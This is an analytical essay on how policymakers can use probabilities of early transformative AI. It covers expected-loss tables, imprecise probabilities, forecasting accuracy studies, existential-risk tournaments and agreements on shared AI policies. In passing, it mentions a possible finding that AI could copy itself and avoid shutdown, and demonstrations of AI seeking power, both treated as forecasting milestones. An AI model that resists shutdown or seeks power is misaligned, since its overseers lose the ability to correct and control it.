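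Greenblatt also argues that work for short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. This lowers the probability of short timelines he needs to justify favoring that work. Suppose work for short timelines has twice the leverage. An extra year of it would be the better choice when p is above 33% if it were useless on long timelines, and when p is above 20% if it were half as useful there as work designed for them. Another reader of Ord's essay doubted that such work does little harm on long timelines, because AI companies use the possibility of early arrival to justify pushing the technology forward.

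In an August interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026), Ord accepted that work on short timelines has special advantages, including being more concrete and more neglected, but Wiblin reports that he still wants a balanced portfolio. The dispute seems to be more about how much extra leverage this work has, and how likely AGI is to arrive early, than about whether the extra leverage exists. Forethought's note on leverage leaves probability aside, which is a sensible way to investigate one part of the dispute.

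Some people deliberately plan for a date they don't expect. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney tentatively suggests focusing on 30th-percentile timelines. This means preparing for the date by which a person thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived, even though they think it will probably come later. Delaney also thinks staff at leading AI companies should focus more on very short timelines, and school students on longer ones. A company researcher and a student could therefore have the same forecast and still be right to prepare for different dates.

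### Acting as if

Even if everyone agreed on the losses, policymakers could act as if they held a belief that they don't hold. Suppose two ministers have to agree on a programme. One puts p at 10% and wants the slow programme, while the other puts it at 70% and wants the crash programme. Both rank the mixed programme second, so they settle on it. Their government now acts as if p were between 31% and 46%, a range that neither minister believes.

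Treating this government as if it held a particular belief would be a poor way to predict what it will do, though economists often predict people's behaviour this way. If new evidence raised both ministers' estimates by 10 percentage points, to 20% and 80%, they would probably settle on the mixed programme again, whereas a single official whose estimate rose from 40% to 50% would switch to the crash programme.

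A choice is also usually consistent with a range of probabilities. Choosing the slow programme is consistent with any p below 31%, including one in a million, so a critic can't infer a p of 10% from that choice.

Implied weights can still expose inconsistency. Suppose the government chooses the mixed programme over the slow one, accepting 20 points of extra loss in the late future to save 45 in the early one, but then refuses a measure that would add 1 point of loss in the late future and save 20 in the early one. The first decision makes sense only if the odds of early arrival, multiplied by k, are above 20/45, and the second only if that product is below 1/20. No values of p and k satisfy both, so at least one decision was a mistake if the government wants the lowest expected loss. A critic can show this without knowing what any minister believes, provided that both decisions concern the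 same future and the same kinds of harm.

### Ranges of probability

The agency could answer that its evidence supports a range of probabilities without favouring any single value within it. Philosophers call such opinions imprecise probabilities. If every value in the range favours the same programme, the agency doesn't need a more exact probability. For example, every p from 5% to 25% favours the slow programme.

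A range from 20% to 60% doesn't determine which programme to choose, because each programme is best at some probability in that range. The agency then needs another rule. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss several, which give different answers here.

| Rule for a range of 20% to 60% | Result |
|---|---|
| Allow any programme that is best for some p in the range | All three |
| Allow only a programme that is best for every p in the range | None |
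| Choose the smallest worst expected loss | Mixed (45, against 52 for crash and 64 for slow) |
| Average each programme's worst and best expected losses, with a chosen weight on the worst | Mixed if that weight is above about 27%, otherwise slow |

Under the averaging rule, the agency has to choose how pessimistic to be instead of choosing a p. If a programme must be best at every estimate, falling short at any one of them is enough to rule it out. Mogensen and Thorstad think that in the carbon tax study this requirement would probably exclude the tax, the subsidy and the combination of the two.

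Greenblatt raises a more practical objection in an exchange about the rule of acting only when an action looks good across a whole range of estimates. He thinks an honest range would run almost from 0 to 100% for most important questions, so people who followed the rule would hardly ever act. The agency's case partly supports him. Under that rule, an agency already running the slow programme can't move to the mixed one, which is worse for any p below 31%. An agency already running the mixed programme can't move back, so the outcome depends on where it started. Greenblatt prefers to act on a best estimate, with extra caution where a mistake could do great harm, but this works only for an organisation that can agree on one.

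Ranges also affect what outsiders can learn. Suppose the agency judges each option by its worst expected loss for p between 20% and 60%. It uses 60% for options that lose more in the early future and 20% for options that lose more in the late one. An observer who could offer it enough choices could find the point where it switches between the two figures. At that point the agency regards the losses in the two futures as equally bad, so the observer would learn about stakes separately from probability. Baccelli proves that, under certain assumptions, choices can identify a set of probabilities this way even when they couldn't identify a probability used on its own. Real agencies make far too few comparable choices for anyone to do this.

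He also warns that the set may mix beliefs with attitudes to uncertainty. Suppose a second agency puts p at exactly 40% but dislikes depending on one future, so it adds a fifth of the gap between the early and late losses to each option's expected loss. The mixed programme scores 40 + 25/5 = 45, the crash programme 44 + 40/5 = 52, and the slow programme 46 + 90/5 = 64. These scores equal the worst expected losses over the first agency's range of 20% to 60%, and the two calculations agree for every other option too. The two agencies would therefore always make the same choice, even though only the second has a precise forecast.

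### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes another way to represent ignorance. In his example, someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The Belief that the die will land on a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides are known to be blank. The gap between the two figures measures ignorance. If she had to name a probability, she might say 1/3, the proportion of stars among the sides she has seen.

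For AI, Lohn would ask experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Their answers give three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N).

He applies this to two groups of forecasters: sceptics, who put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.001, and a concerned group, who put it at 0.25. The sceptics could have C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5, and the concerned group could have C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998. Dividing C by C + N gives 0.0005/0.5 = 0.001 for the sceptics and 0.0005/0.002 = 0.25 for the concerned group. On these figures, the estimates differ 250-fold even though both groups have the same Belief, 0.0005. The groups agree about the evidence for extinction but disagree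 about the evidence against it, so Plausibility is about 0.5 for the sceptics and 0.998 for the concerned group.

Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility, and he thinks the groups' actual arguments suggest that their Beliefs differ. Still, his two questions would help officials find out what experts disagree about. They would also show whether an expert who says 25% has strong evidence or is mostly ignorant, which can't be determined from a single probability.

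Lohn doesn't give a rule for deciding what to do. Suppose one of the agency's advisers has the sceptics' three numbers for early arrival, and another has the concerned group's.

| How the agency uses the numbers | Choice on the sceptical adviser's numbers | Choice on the concerned adviser's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Treat Belief as p | Slow (p = 0.05%) | Slow (p = 0.05%) |
| Use C/(C + N) as p | Slow (0.1%) | Slow (25%) |
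| Divide ignorance equally between early and late | Slow (25%) | Crash (50%) |
| Treat Plausibility as p | Crash (50%) | Crash (99.85%) |
| Minimise the worst expected loss between Belief and Plausibility | Mixed | Mixed |

The agency could defend any of the three programmes with the same evidence. The rule matters as much as the choice of p did, and it's harder for the public to see. Even converting the three numbers into a probability requires a judgement about what to do with ignorance, since dividing it equally also raises the sceptical adviser's probability from 0.1% to 25%.

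Lohn suggests that great ignorance could produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that motivate more aggressive policy. But someone who knows nothing must give a Plausibility of 1 both to catastrophe and to no catastrophe. A government that responds only to the first needs a reason, and the natural one is that a catastrophe would be much worse than an unnecessary precaution. That argument is about stakes, and it still doesn't determine how much precaution is worth taking.

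The method for combining experts' judgements also matters. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If each expert assigns the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32%. If each assigns the rest to no catastrophe, one standard method gives about 4% and another gives 3%. An agency that treated these figures as p would choose the mixed programme at 32% and the slow one at 4% or 3%. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of methods is a serious shortcoming, and says his main aim is to describe and communicate risk better.

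### When "probability" is the right word

Critics can fairly speak of an implied probability if the agency has published its losses and says it chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. A policymaker who accepts those losses and that rule, and picks the mixed programme, is logically committed to a p between 31% and 46%. She may not have noticed this, and she can respond by changing her losses, her rule or her choice.

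When governments publish neither their losses nor their decision rule, as most do not, "implied weight" is a more accurate term than "belief". Wald's theorem shows that many choices can be justified by some set of weights, but not that those weights describe anyone's expectations. An official accused of secretly believing in a 31% chance of early arrival can honestly deny it, and the argument then turns to her state of mind, which nobody can check. A critic would do better to say that anyone who accepts the table's losses and wants the lowest expected loss needs a p of at least 31% to prefer the mixed programme to the slow one. The official can then dispute the losses, the rule or the probability, but she can't answer the criticism by saying that she has no forecast.

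## Does stating probabilities improve decisions?

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", and he thought they meant the odds were good. The general who wrote the report had expected readers to understand the phrase as "not too good". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) uses the story to show how vague language can mislead decision-makers. The agency could be misled in the same way, because an adviser who calls early arrival "unlikely" might mean 10%, which favours the slow programme, or 40%, which favours the mixed one.

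If the agency writes down 40%, outsiders can ask what evidence supports the figure and check whether the mixed programme follows from it. They can also compare departments. Suppose the training department plans as if early arrival had a 10% chance, while the emergency planners assume 60%. Each plan may look sensible by itself. Writing down both figures would reveal the conflict, which the plans alone might not, because most choices are consistent with a wide range of probabilities.

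Written forecasts can also be scored once the outcome is known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An adviser who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. One who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

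### The case against numerical risk estimates

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor ask what could justify a figure for the risk that AI causes human extinction. A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, a group forecasters call a reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI, but these provide little evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

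A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid strike large enough to wreck global agriculture, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to work out how large a disastrous one would be. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, because the risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern the technology.

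That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. A quarter of the experts put it at 0.25% or less, and a quarter at 12% or more. The median among "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, was 0.38%. Participants were paid to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

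Narayanan and Kapoor argue against deciding whom to trust by their record on other questions, because a record can't show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Under the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

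The figure is so large because the two forecasters differ on only 1% of events, and even on those their expected scores differ by around 0.01. Averaged over all events, the difference is around 0.01². Luck makes the scores vary far more, with a variance of about 0.1. The number of forecasts needed grows with that variance divided by the square of the difference, which gives something like 1/0.01⁴, or a hundred million.

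This calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores are identical on 99% of them, and most of the luck cancels out. The better forecaster's average advantage is then about 0.01²/4 per question, and the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.01/2, so roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of those would involve events rarer than 1%. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. If someone gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and none happens, either her figures are too high or she got a result that had only a 5% chance of occurring.

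So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call such exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable". The stronger objection is that AI extinction lacks a reference class. Nobody has 300 comparable cases, and someone who is good at judging rare floods or coups may still be wrong about AI.

They also suspect that estimates are too high, for two reasons. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report a figure from the high end of her range. This second reason is weaker than it looks. If she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the risk is 0.1% and a one-third chance that it is 10%, her best report is the average, 3.4%, even though she thinks 0.1% is more likely to be correct. An agency that wants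 the lowest expected loss should also use 3.4%, because expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. The figure would mislead only readers who took it for her most likely value.

### The forecasters' reply

An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replied that everyone who argues about AI policy is already making forecasts, and that words such as "negligible" make those forecasts hard to examine. With numbers, people who disagree can explain what would change their minds. In the employee's example, a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. The sceptic sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise her estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand if it happened. The worried person thinks such an attack is 80% likely, so it would raise his estimate only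 to 10.2%.

The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. If there is a 1% chance of an event that would make the risk one in a thousand, the risk today must be at least one in 100,000, which is ten times her figure of one in a million. This mistake supports the reply's own argument, since nobody could have found it if she had called the catastrophe "negligible" and the attack "unlikely".

The reply also cites Metaculus's record on Ukraine. Its forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion began. On 9 February, a news site had published an article saying that Russia would not invade. This is one success picked afterwards, and the forecasters could watch troops gathering at a border. No evidence that clear is available for AI extinction. A better argument is that governments have to divide money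 among asteroids, climate change and AI. Solid evidence that one danger is tiny doesn't justify neglecting another that may be much larger but is harder to estimate.

The two sides are closer than the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay suggests. They accept forecasts of nearer milestones, such as test results or effects on jobs, because these can be checked, which makes a good forecasting record informative. They worry, though, about how the milestones are defined. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy. The Metaculus reply says that the exact spread of catastrophe estimates matters less than identifying the events that would come before a catastrophe.

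An agency could therefore collect and score milestone forecasts while people continue to disagree about extinction. It would still have to use the milestones to estimate p, the probability of early arrival, and the size of the losses, and a forecaster's good record on milestones doesn't show that they can make those estimates well.

### Do numbers make officials reckless?

Critics of numerical estimates also fear that numbers make guesses look scientific, so that officials take bigger risks on weak evidence. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials at two American military colleges. At the first college, 208 officials read fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces. A randomly chosen group saw probabilities as phrases such as "likely", and the rest saw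 percentages. Another 1,458 people, recruited online, did the same exercise. The 199 officials at the second college read only one version of the hostage story.

Percentages reduced support for action on a seven-point scale by 0.45 points among the online participants and by 0.81 points at the second college (from 5.33 to 4.52). At the first college, support fell by only 0.10 points on average, which could easily be chance. Percentages also increased willingness to wait for more information at the second college, from 3.14 to 4.11. No group became consistently more eager to act.

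As the researchers say, more caution isn't always better. The percentages may also have changed what the stories meant. The researchers replaced each phrase with a figure near the middle of an official range, so by their rule "unlikely" became 35%. But an earlier review they cite found that people understand "unlikely" as 16%. In the hostage story the word described the chance of hurting civilians, so readers of the numerical version may have been judging a raid more dangerous to civilians.

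In a second experiment, the 208 officials and another 1,561 people online estimated probabilities themselves. They answered 35 questions, mostly factual ones such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, and the gap online was 11%. Other ways of converting the phrases into numbers cut these gaps to as little as 6% and 4%. People using percentages gave more extreme answers, and the least accurate people accounted for most of the gap in scores. Among those who scored better than the median, the format made no significant difference.

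Using words doesn't prevent overconfidence, though. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports a much larger study, in which 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners made over 63,000 estimates. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave 10% were true 32% of the time. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. If the agency's advisers were equally overconfident, an estimate of 10% would mean a real chance of 32%. The agency would choose the slow programme, although the mixed one would be slightly better. It would lose only 0.8 points by this mistake, because 32% is so close to the switching probability.

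Some randomly chosen officials first spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest. This is a useful gain for so little effort, but they would still have done better by answering 50% to every question. The survey measured quick judgements, mostly about present facts, and officials might do better with more time and help from colleagues. But they were even more overconfident on the smaller set of questions about the future.

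The officials also tended to favor whatever the question proposed. When the researchers asked one group for the chance that a statement was true and another for the chance of its opposite, the average answers added up to 110%. An agency should therefore ask some advisers how likely early arrival is and others how likely late arrival is. If the two averages add up to more than 100%, the wording has affected the answers.

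### How much precision is useful?

Friedman, Baker and colleagues examined 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, a tournament on world politics sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of one of a few equal categories, as if the forecasters had used words, and measured how much the Brier scores worsened. The table gives the median result across 380 questions.

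| Forecasters | Rounded to seven categories | Rounded to three | Rounded to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.2% worse | 3.6% worse | 9.9% worse |
| Trained, working in groups | 2.4% worse | 11.0% worse | 30.1% worse |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% worse | 54.7% worse | 141.7% worse |
| All | 1.2% worse | 7.3% worse | 22.1% worse |

For most people, seven probability categories preserve nearly all the useful detail in a forecast, but two or three lose a lot of it. The best forecasters lose the most because their small distinctions are informative. An hour's training and forecasting experience were each associated with more informative detail, while education and mathematical skill made little difference once the researchers allowed for accuracy. Nobody in this study forecast in words, so it doesn't contradict the finding that percentages encourage extreme answers. An agency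 could reasonably ask its advisers for percentages, train them, and ignore small differences until those advisers have a track record.

Rounding can change the agency's decision. With three equal categories, the midpoints are about 17%, 50% and 83%, and none of these falls in the band from 31% to 46% where the mixed programme is best. An adviser who believes p is 40% would have to report "medium". The agency would interpret this as 50% and choose the crash programme. At the adviser's estimate, that programme has an expected loss of 44, compared with 40 for the mixed one. With seven categories, 40% would round to about 36%, and the agency would choose the mixed programme.

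The seven categories are too coarse for rare catastrophes. The lowest runs from 0 to 14%, so an adviser who puts a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and another who puts it at 10% would both choose that category. If a safety measure is worth funding only when the catastrophe's probability is above 1%, the first adviser should oppose funding it and the second should support it. A better scale for such risks would have separate categories for 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

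It is less clear that advisers could use such a scale well. Rounding the superforecasters' estimates in that lowest category made their median Brier score 32% worse, so the detail in those estimates was informative. Across all forecasters, the same rounding improved the median score by 0.5% but worsened the mean. AI policy most needs precision about small probabilities, and the evidence that people can provide it comes mainly from superforecasters answering questions about the near future.

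### Probability and false precision

Saying "39.7%" instead of "about 40%" implies a method that can distinguish 39.7% from 41%, and nobody has one for AI timelines. The agency doesn't need one either, because a range is enough when the same programme is the best choice at every value in it.

*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes the probability of a statement from an analyst's confidence in that estimate. An adviser can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but may have hardly any evidence when she gives a 50% chance of early arrival. She should tell the agency how little evidence she has, since this affects whether it should pay for more research before deciding. The gap between Lohn's Belief and Plausibility conveys something similar.

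The percentages in the hostage experiment were multiples of five, and every participant read that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. The result is reassuring for rounded figures that come with such a warning, but it doesn't show how officials would react to false precision, such as "39.7%" in a report full of equations.

Readers can't tell from a probability alone, even a rounded one, how worried to be. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. They would have reserved the label for people whose figure was about a thousand times lower. An agency that publishes a probability should also state what it concludes from it, for instance that the mixed programme is best for any p between 31% and 46%.

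Organisations that prefer words to numbers can at least test the words. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) compared the official sets of probability phrases used by the IPCC and by American and British intelligence with sets based on evidence about how people use the words. Readers understood the evidence-based sets better.

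### Scenarios compared with forecasts

Advocates of planning without forecasts also have experimental evidence. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a fishery policy that would serve both the economy and the environment. Each participant used a computer display that presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as a forecast with probabilities. The researchers had identified 18 policies with relatively high expected value, five of which also did well across a wide range of futures, according to a Maven's Notebook report on a talk by Andrew Parker, one of the researchers (*Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios*, 2023).

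Seeing probabilities didn't seem to help the forecast group. Both groups explored the options in similar ways and were equally good at finding policies with high expected value, but the scenario group chose robust policies significantly more often, apparently because its members paid more attention to the worst futures. People in the forecast group were more likely to say they had imagined a single future and planned for it.

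This supports Lempert's view that people should look at how a plan could fail before they argue about likelihood. But the researchers had decided in advance which futures to include and which policies counted as robust, so the result doesn't show that the scenario group would have had better fisheries. The agency's problem is also harder, because protection against early arrival has a downside if arrival is late. If the agency chose by the worst case in its table, it would pick the mixed programme over the slow one whether p was 40% or 1%, and at 1% that would be a poor choice.

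Parker himself warned that scenarios can mislead people about probability. Readers may assume that the listed scenarios are equally likely. They may also find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes the whole story less likely. Analysts could combine the two methods by showing officials the losses in each future first, then asking them for probabilities. Gong's team compared the two displays separately, so it is still unknown whether this order works better.

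### What applies to AI policy?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether stating probabilities improves decisions about AI policy. The nearest recent study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), measured opinions. It surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about a book, co-written by Soares, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Afterwards, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and none raised them. People who chose to attend such an event aren't typical officials, but the result suggests that an agency should expect newcomers' estimates to be less stable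 than experts'.

Some benefits of stating probabilities should apply to AI because they don't depend on the forecasts being accurate. Readers can misunderstand "a fair chance" of controlling an AI system as easily as "a fair chance" of holding a beach. An agency can also find contradictions between its departments' probabilities before the outcome is known. Overconfidence probably applies to AI too, since officials in the NATO study were overconfident on almost every subject.

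The gains from precision are much less certain. On average, the tournament's volunteers made their predictions only 76 days before the questions closed, and they could learn from hundreds of results. Sarma and colleagues report that too few AI forecasts have resolved to check anyone's calibration. Scoring forecasts of milestones would help, but more slowly than you'd expect from the number of questions. Forty forecasts about test scores may all depend on whether one new training method works, so an adviser could get most of them right or wrong for a single reason.

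A forecast also has to be relevant to the decision. Sarma and colleagues think officials have underused forecasts partly because knowing that an event has a 20% chance doesn't help them much in judging whether a policy would change that chance. They recommend asking how the forecast would differ under different policies. The agency considering a treaty would ask its advisers for two values of p, one with the treaty and one without. If they answered 30% and 40%, the agency could compare the benefit of that reduction with the treaty's cost. It could score only one of the two forecasts, though, because it would either sign the treaty or not.

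## Does stating the weights reopen disputes about timelines?

If the agency announces a 40% chance of early arrival, anyone who puts it at 10% or 70% can dispute the figure. A meeting about training budgets could become another argument about when transformative AI will arrive, and the agency might end up choosing no policy. Some people who work on AI policy would therefore leave the figure out and look for measures that everyone can support. Their worry is reasonable if such arguments rarely end and people must settle them before choosing a policy.

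### What happened when forecasters tried to persuade one another

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the median superforecaster did. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* shows that the two sides also disagreed about danger in general. The median specialist gave human extinction from any cause a 6% chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. People who gave high risk estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons too, which suggests that part of the dispute isn't about AI.

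Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, despite bonuses for persuading others. The format may have been part of the reason. In comments on the announcement, one participant recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Replies often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten the question. Another had wanted to set up calls to explore the disagreements. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

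In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again, giving 22 people eight weeks to talk, including on video calls. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the 11 "concerned" participants as specialists recommended by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the 11 "sceptics" were superforecasters. Lohn used these groups' figures, though the question covered any existential catastrophe, not only extinction. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that the arguments they had heard were not the reason their figures changed.

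Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could also summarise the other's arguments well. One reader noticed, though, that the sceptics' summary left out the point the concerned group had put first, that humanity survives only if many things go right.

The groups hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive. In both, the median forecast was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large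 animals after humans arrived.

The researchers also asked which events before 2030 would change people's minds most. One of the best candidates was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, who were 22.7 percentage points apart, by only 1.2 points. The concerned group would learn most from progress in alignment research, and the sceptics from demonstrations of AI seeking power or from the development of lethal technologies.

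Scientists in other fields aren't much easier to persuade. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had run joint studies with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that no one's had, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

Forecasters' track records don't yet show whose long-run forecasts to trust either. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, while experts had given 24.6%. The experts did better on these questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects, and people's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on existential risk.

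### Events move forecasts more than arguments do

Timeline estimates have proved easier to change than estimates of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. The experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), if it comes this century, was 2047, slightly earlier than the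 experts' 2050.

AI had improved faster than most of the panel expected, which is probably why the superforecasters changed their forecasts the most. Nobody had paid the panelists to persuade one another. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

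Even if experts agreed completely, much uncertainty would remain. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The agency can accept the second half, because a probability already allows for it.

Forecasts that are updated as events unfold can also reverse direction, which opponents of a policy can use against it. When Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen published *AI 2027* in April 2025, their median dates for AI that can do virtually everything humans can do were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November, these medians had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033. A year later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead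 and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI would probably be able to replace a company's human researchers sometime in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029.

Suppose the sponsors of a safety law had justified it with the April 2025 dates. An opponent could have said in November that the sponsors' own experts no longer believed those dates, and the sponsors could have argued the opposite a year later. It is hard to tell how often such arguments have defeated a real policy, since legislators seldom give a timeline as the reason for a vote. But a law that depends on one group's median date is clearly vulnerable to them.

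### Agreeing on measures and leaving out the reasons

The alternative is what constitutional lawyers call an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people settle on a practical measure without settling why it is right. Such agreements are useful when the practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute won't end soon. The countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights agreed on a list of rights despite very different philosophies. In AI policy, people worried about present-day weapons and people worried about far more capable future systems have campaigned together for rules on military AI.

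Supporters of this approach also argue that public quarrels harm a field. In 2003 two prominent scientists, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, argued about what nanotechnology could do, and the public was left with a caricature of the field. By contrast, scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a common position on policy and helped to bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. A few chosen cases can't show that unity caused the success. The opponents of missile defence also agreed about much more than the measure itself, including how nuclear deterrence worked, so their example is weak evidence of what happens when people support a measure without giving their reasons.

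*AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" provide the best recent example in AI. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both teams spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. In November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, that it will behave like a normal technology until it can do nearly everything people can, and that it would stop being normal if it reached that point within a decade. They also agreed on a list of policies they consider "sensible in any possible future world".

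| What both teams support | What they left open |
|---|---|
| Independent audits, reports on safety measures, and protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers | How strict the audits should be, and what happens to a model that fails |
| Research on aligning AI | How much to spend, and whether other ways of controlling AI would be enough without it |
| Keeping current AI from running critical systems by itself | When, if ever, to relax this |
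| Technical experts in government | How many, and how soon |
| Spreading useful AI through the economy | How fast |
| Watching for rapid AI improvement in secret | What a government should do if it finds some |

Some of these gaps follow directly from the teams' forecasts. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect controls other than alignment to fail as AI becomes more capable than people, so they consider alignment research extremely important. Narayanan and Kapoor think those other controls will help manage AI's effects, and they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Both teams could endorse a sentence in favour of investing in alignment while having very different amounts of money in mind.

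But the statement is weak evidence that forecasts should be hidden, because it includes its authors' own. It gives the three median dates and the 50-year estimate, and both teams still endorsed the list. They were researchers writing voluntarily, with no money to divide, so they agreed more easily than a finance ministry would. Still, they supported the same audits after stating very different timelines.

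The statement's shared policies have also lasted better than its shared forecasts. Both teams thought that AI able to do nearly everything people can would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely". The forecast Lifland and colleagues published a year later is hard to reconcile with that view, but it gives no reason to drop the audits.

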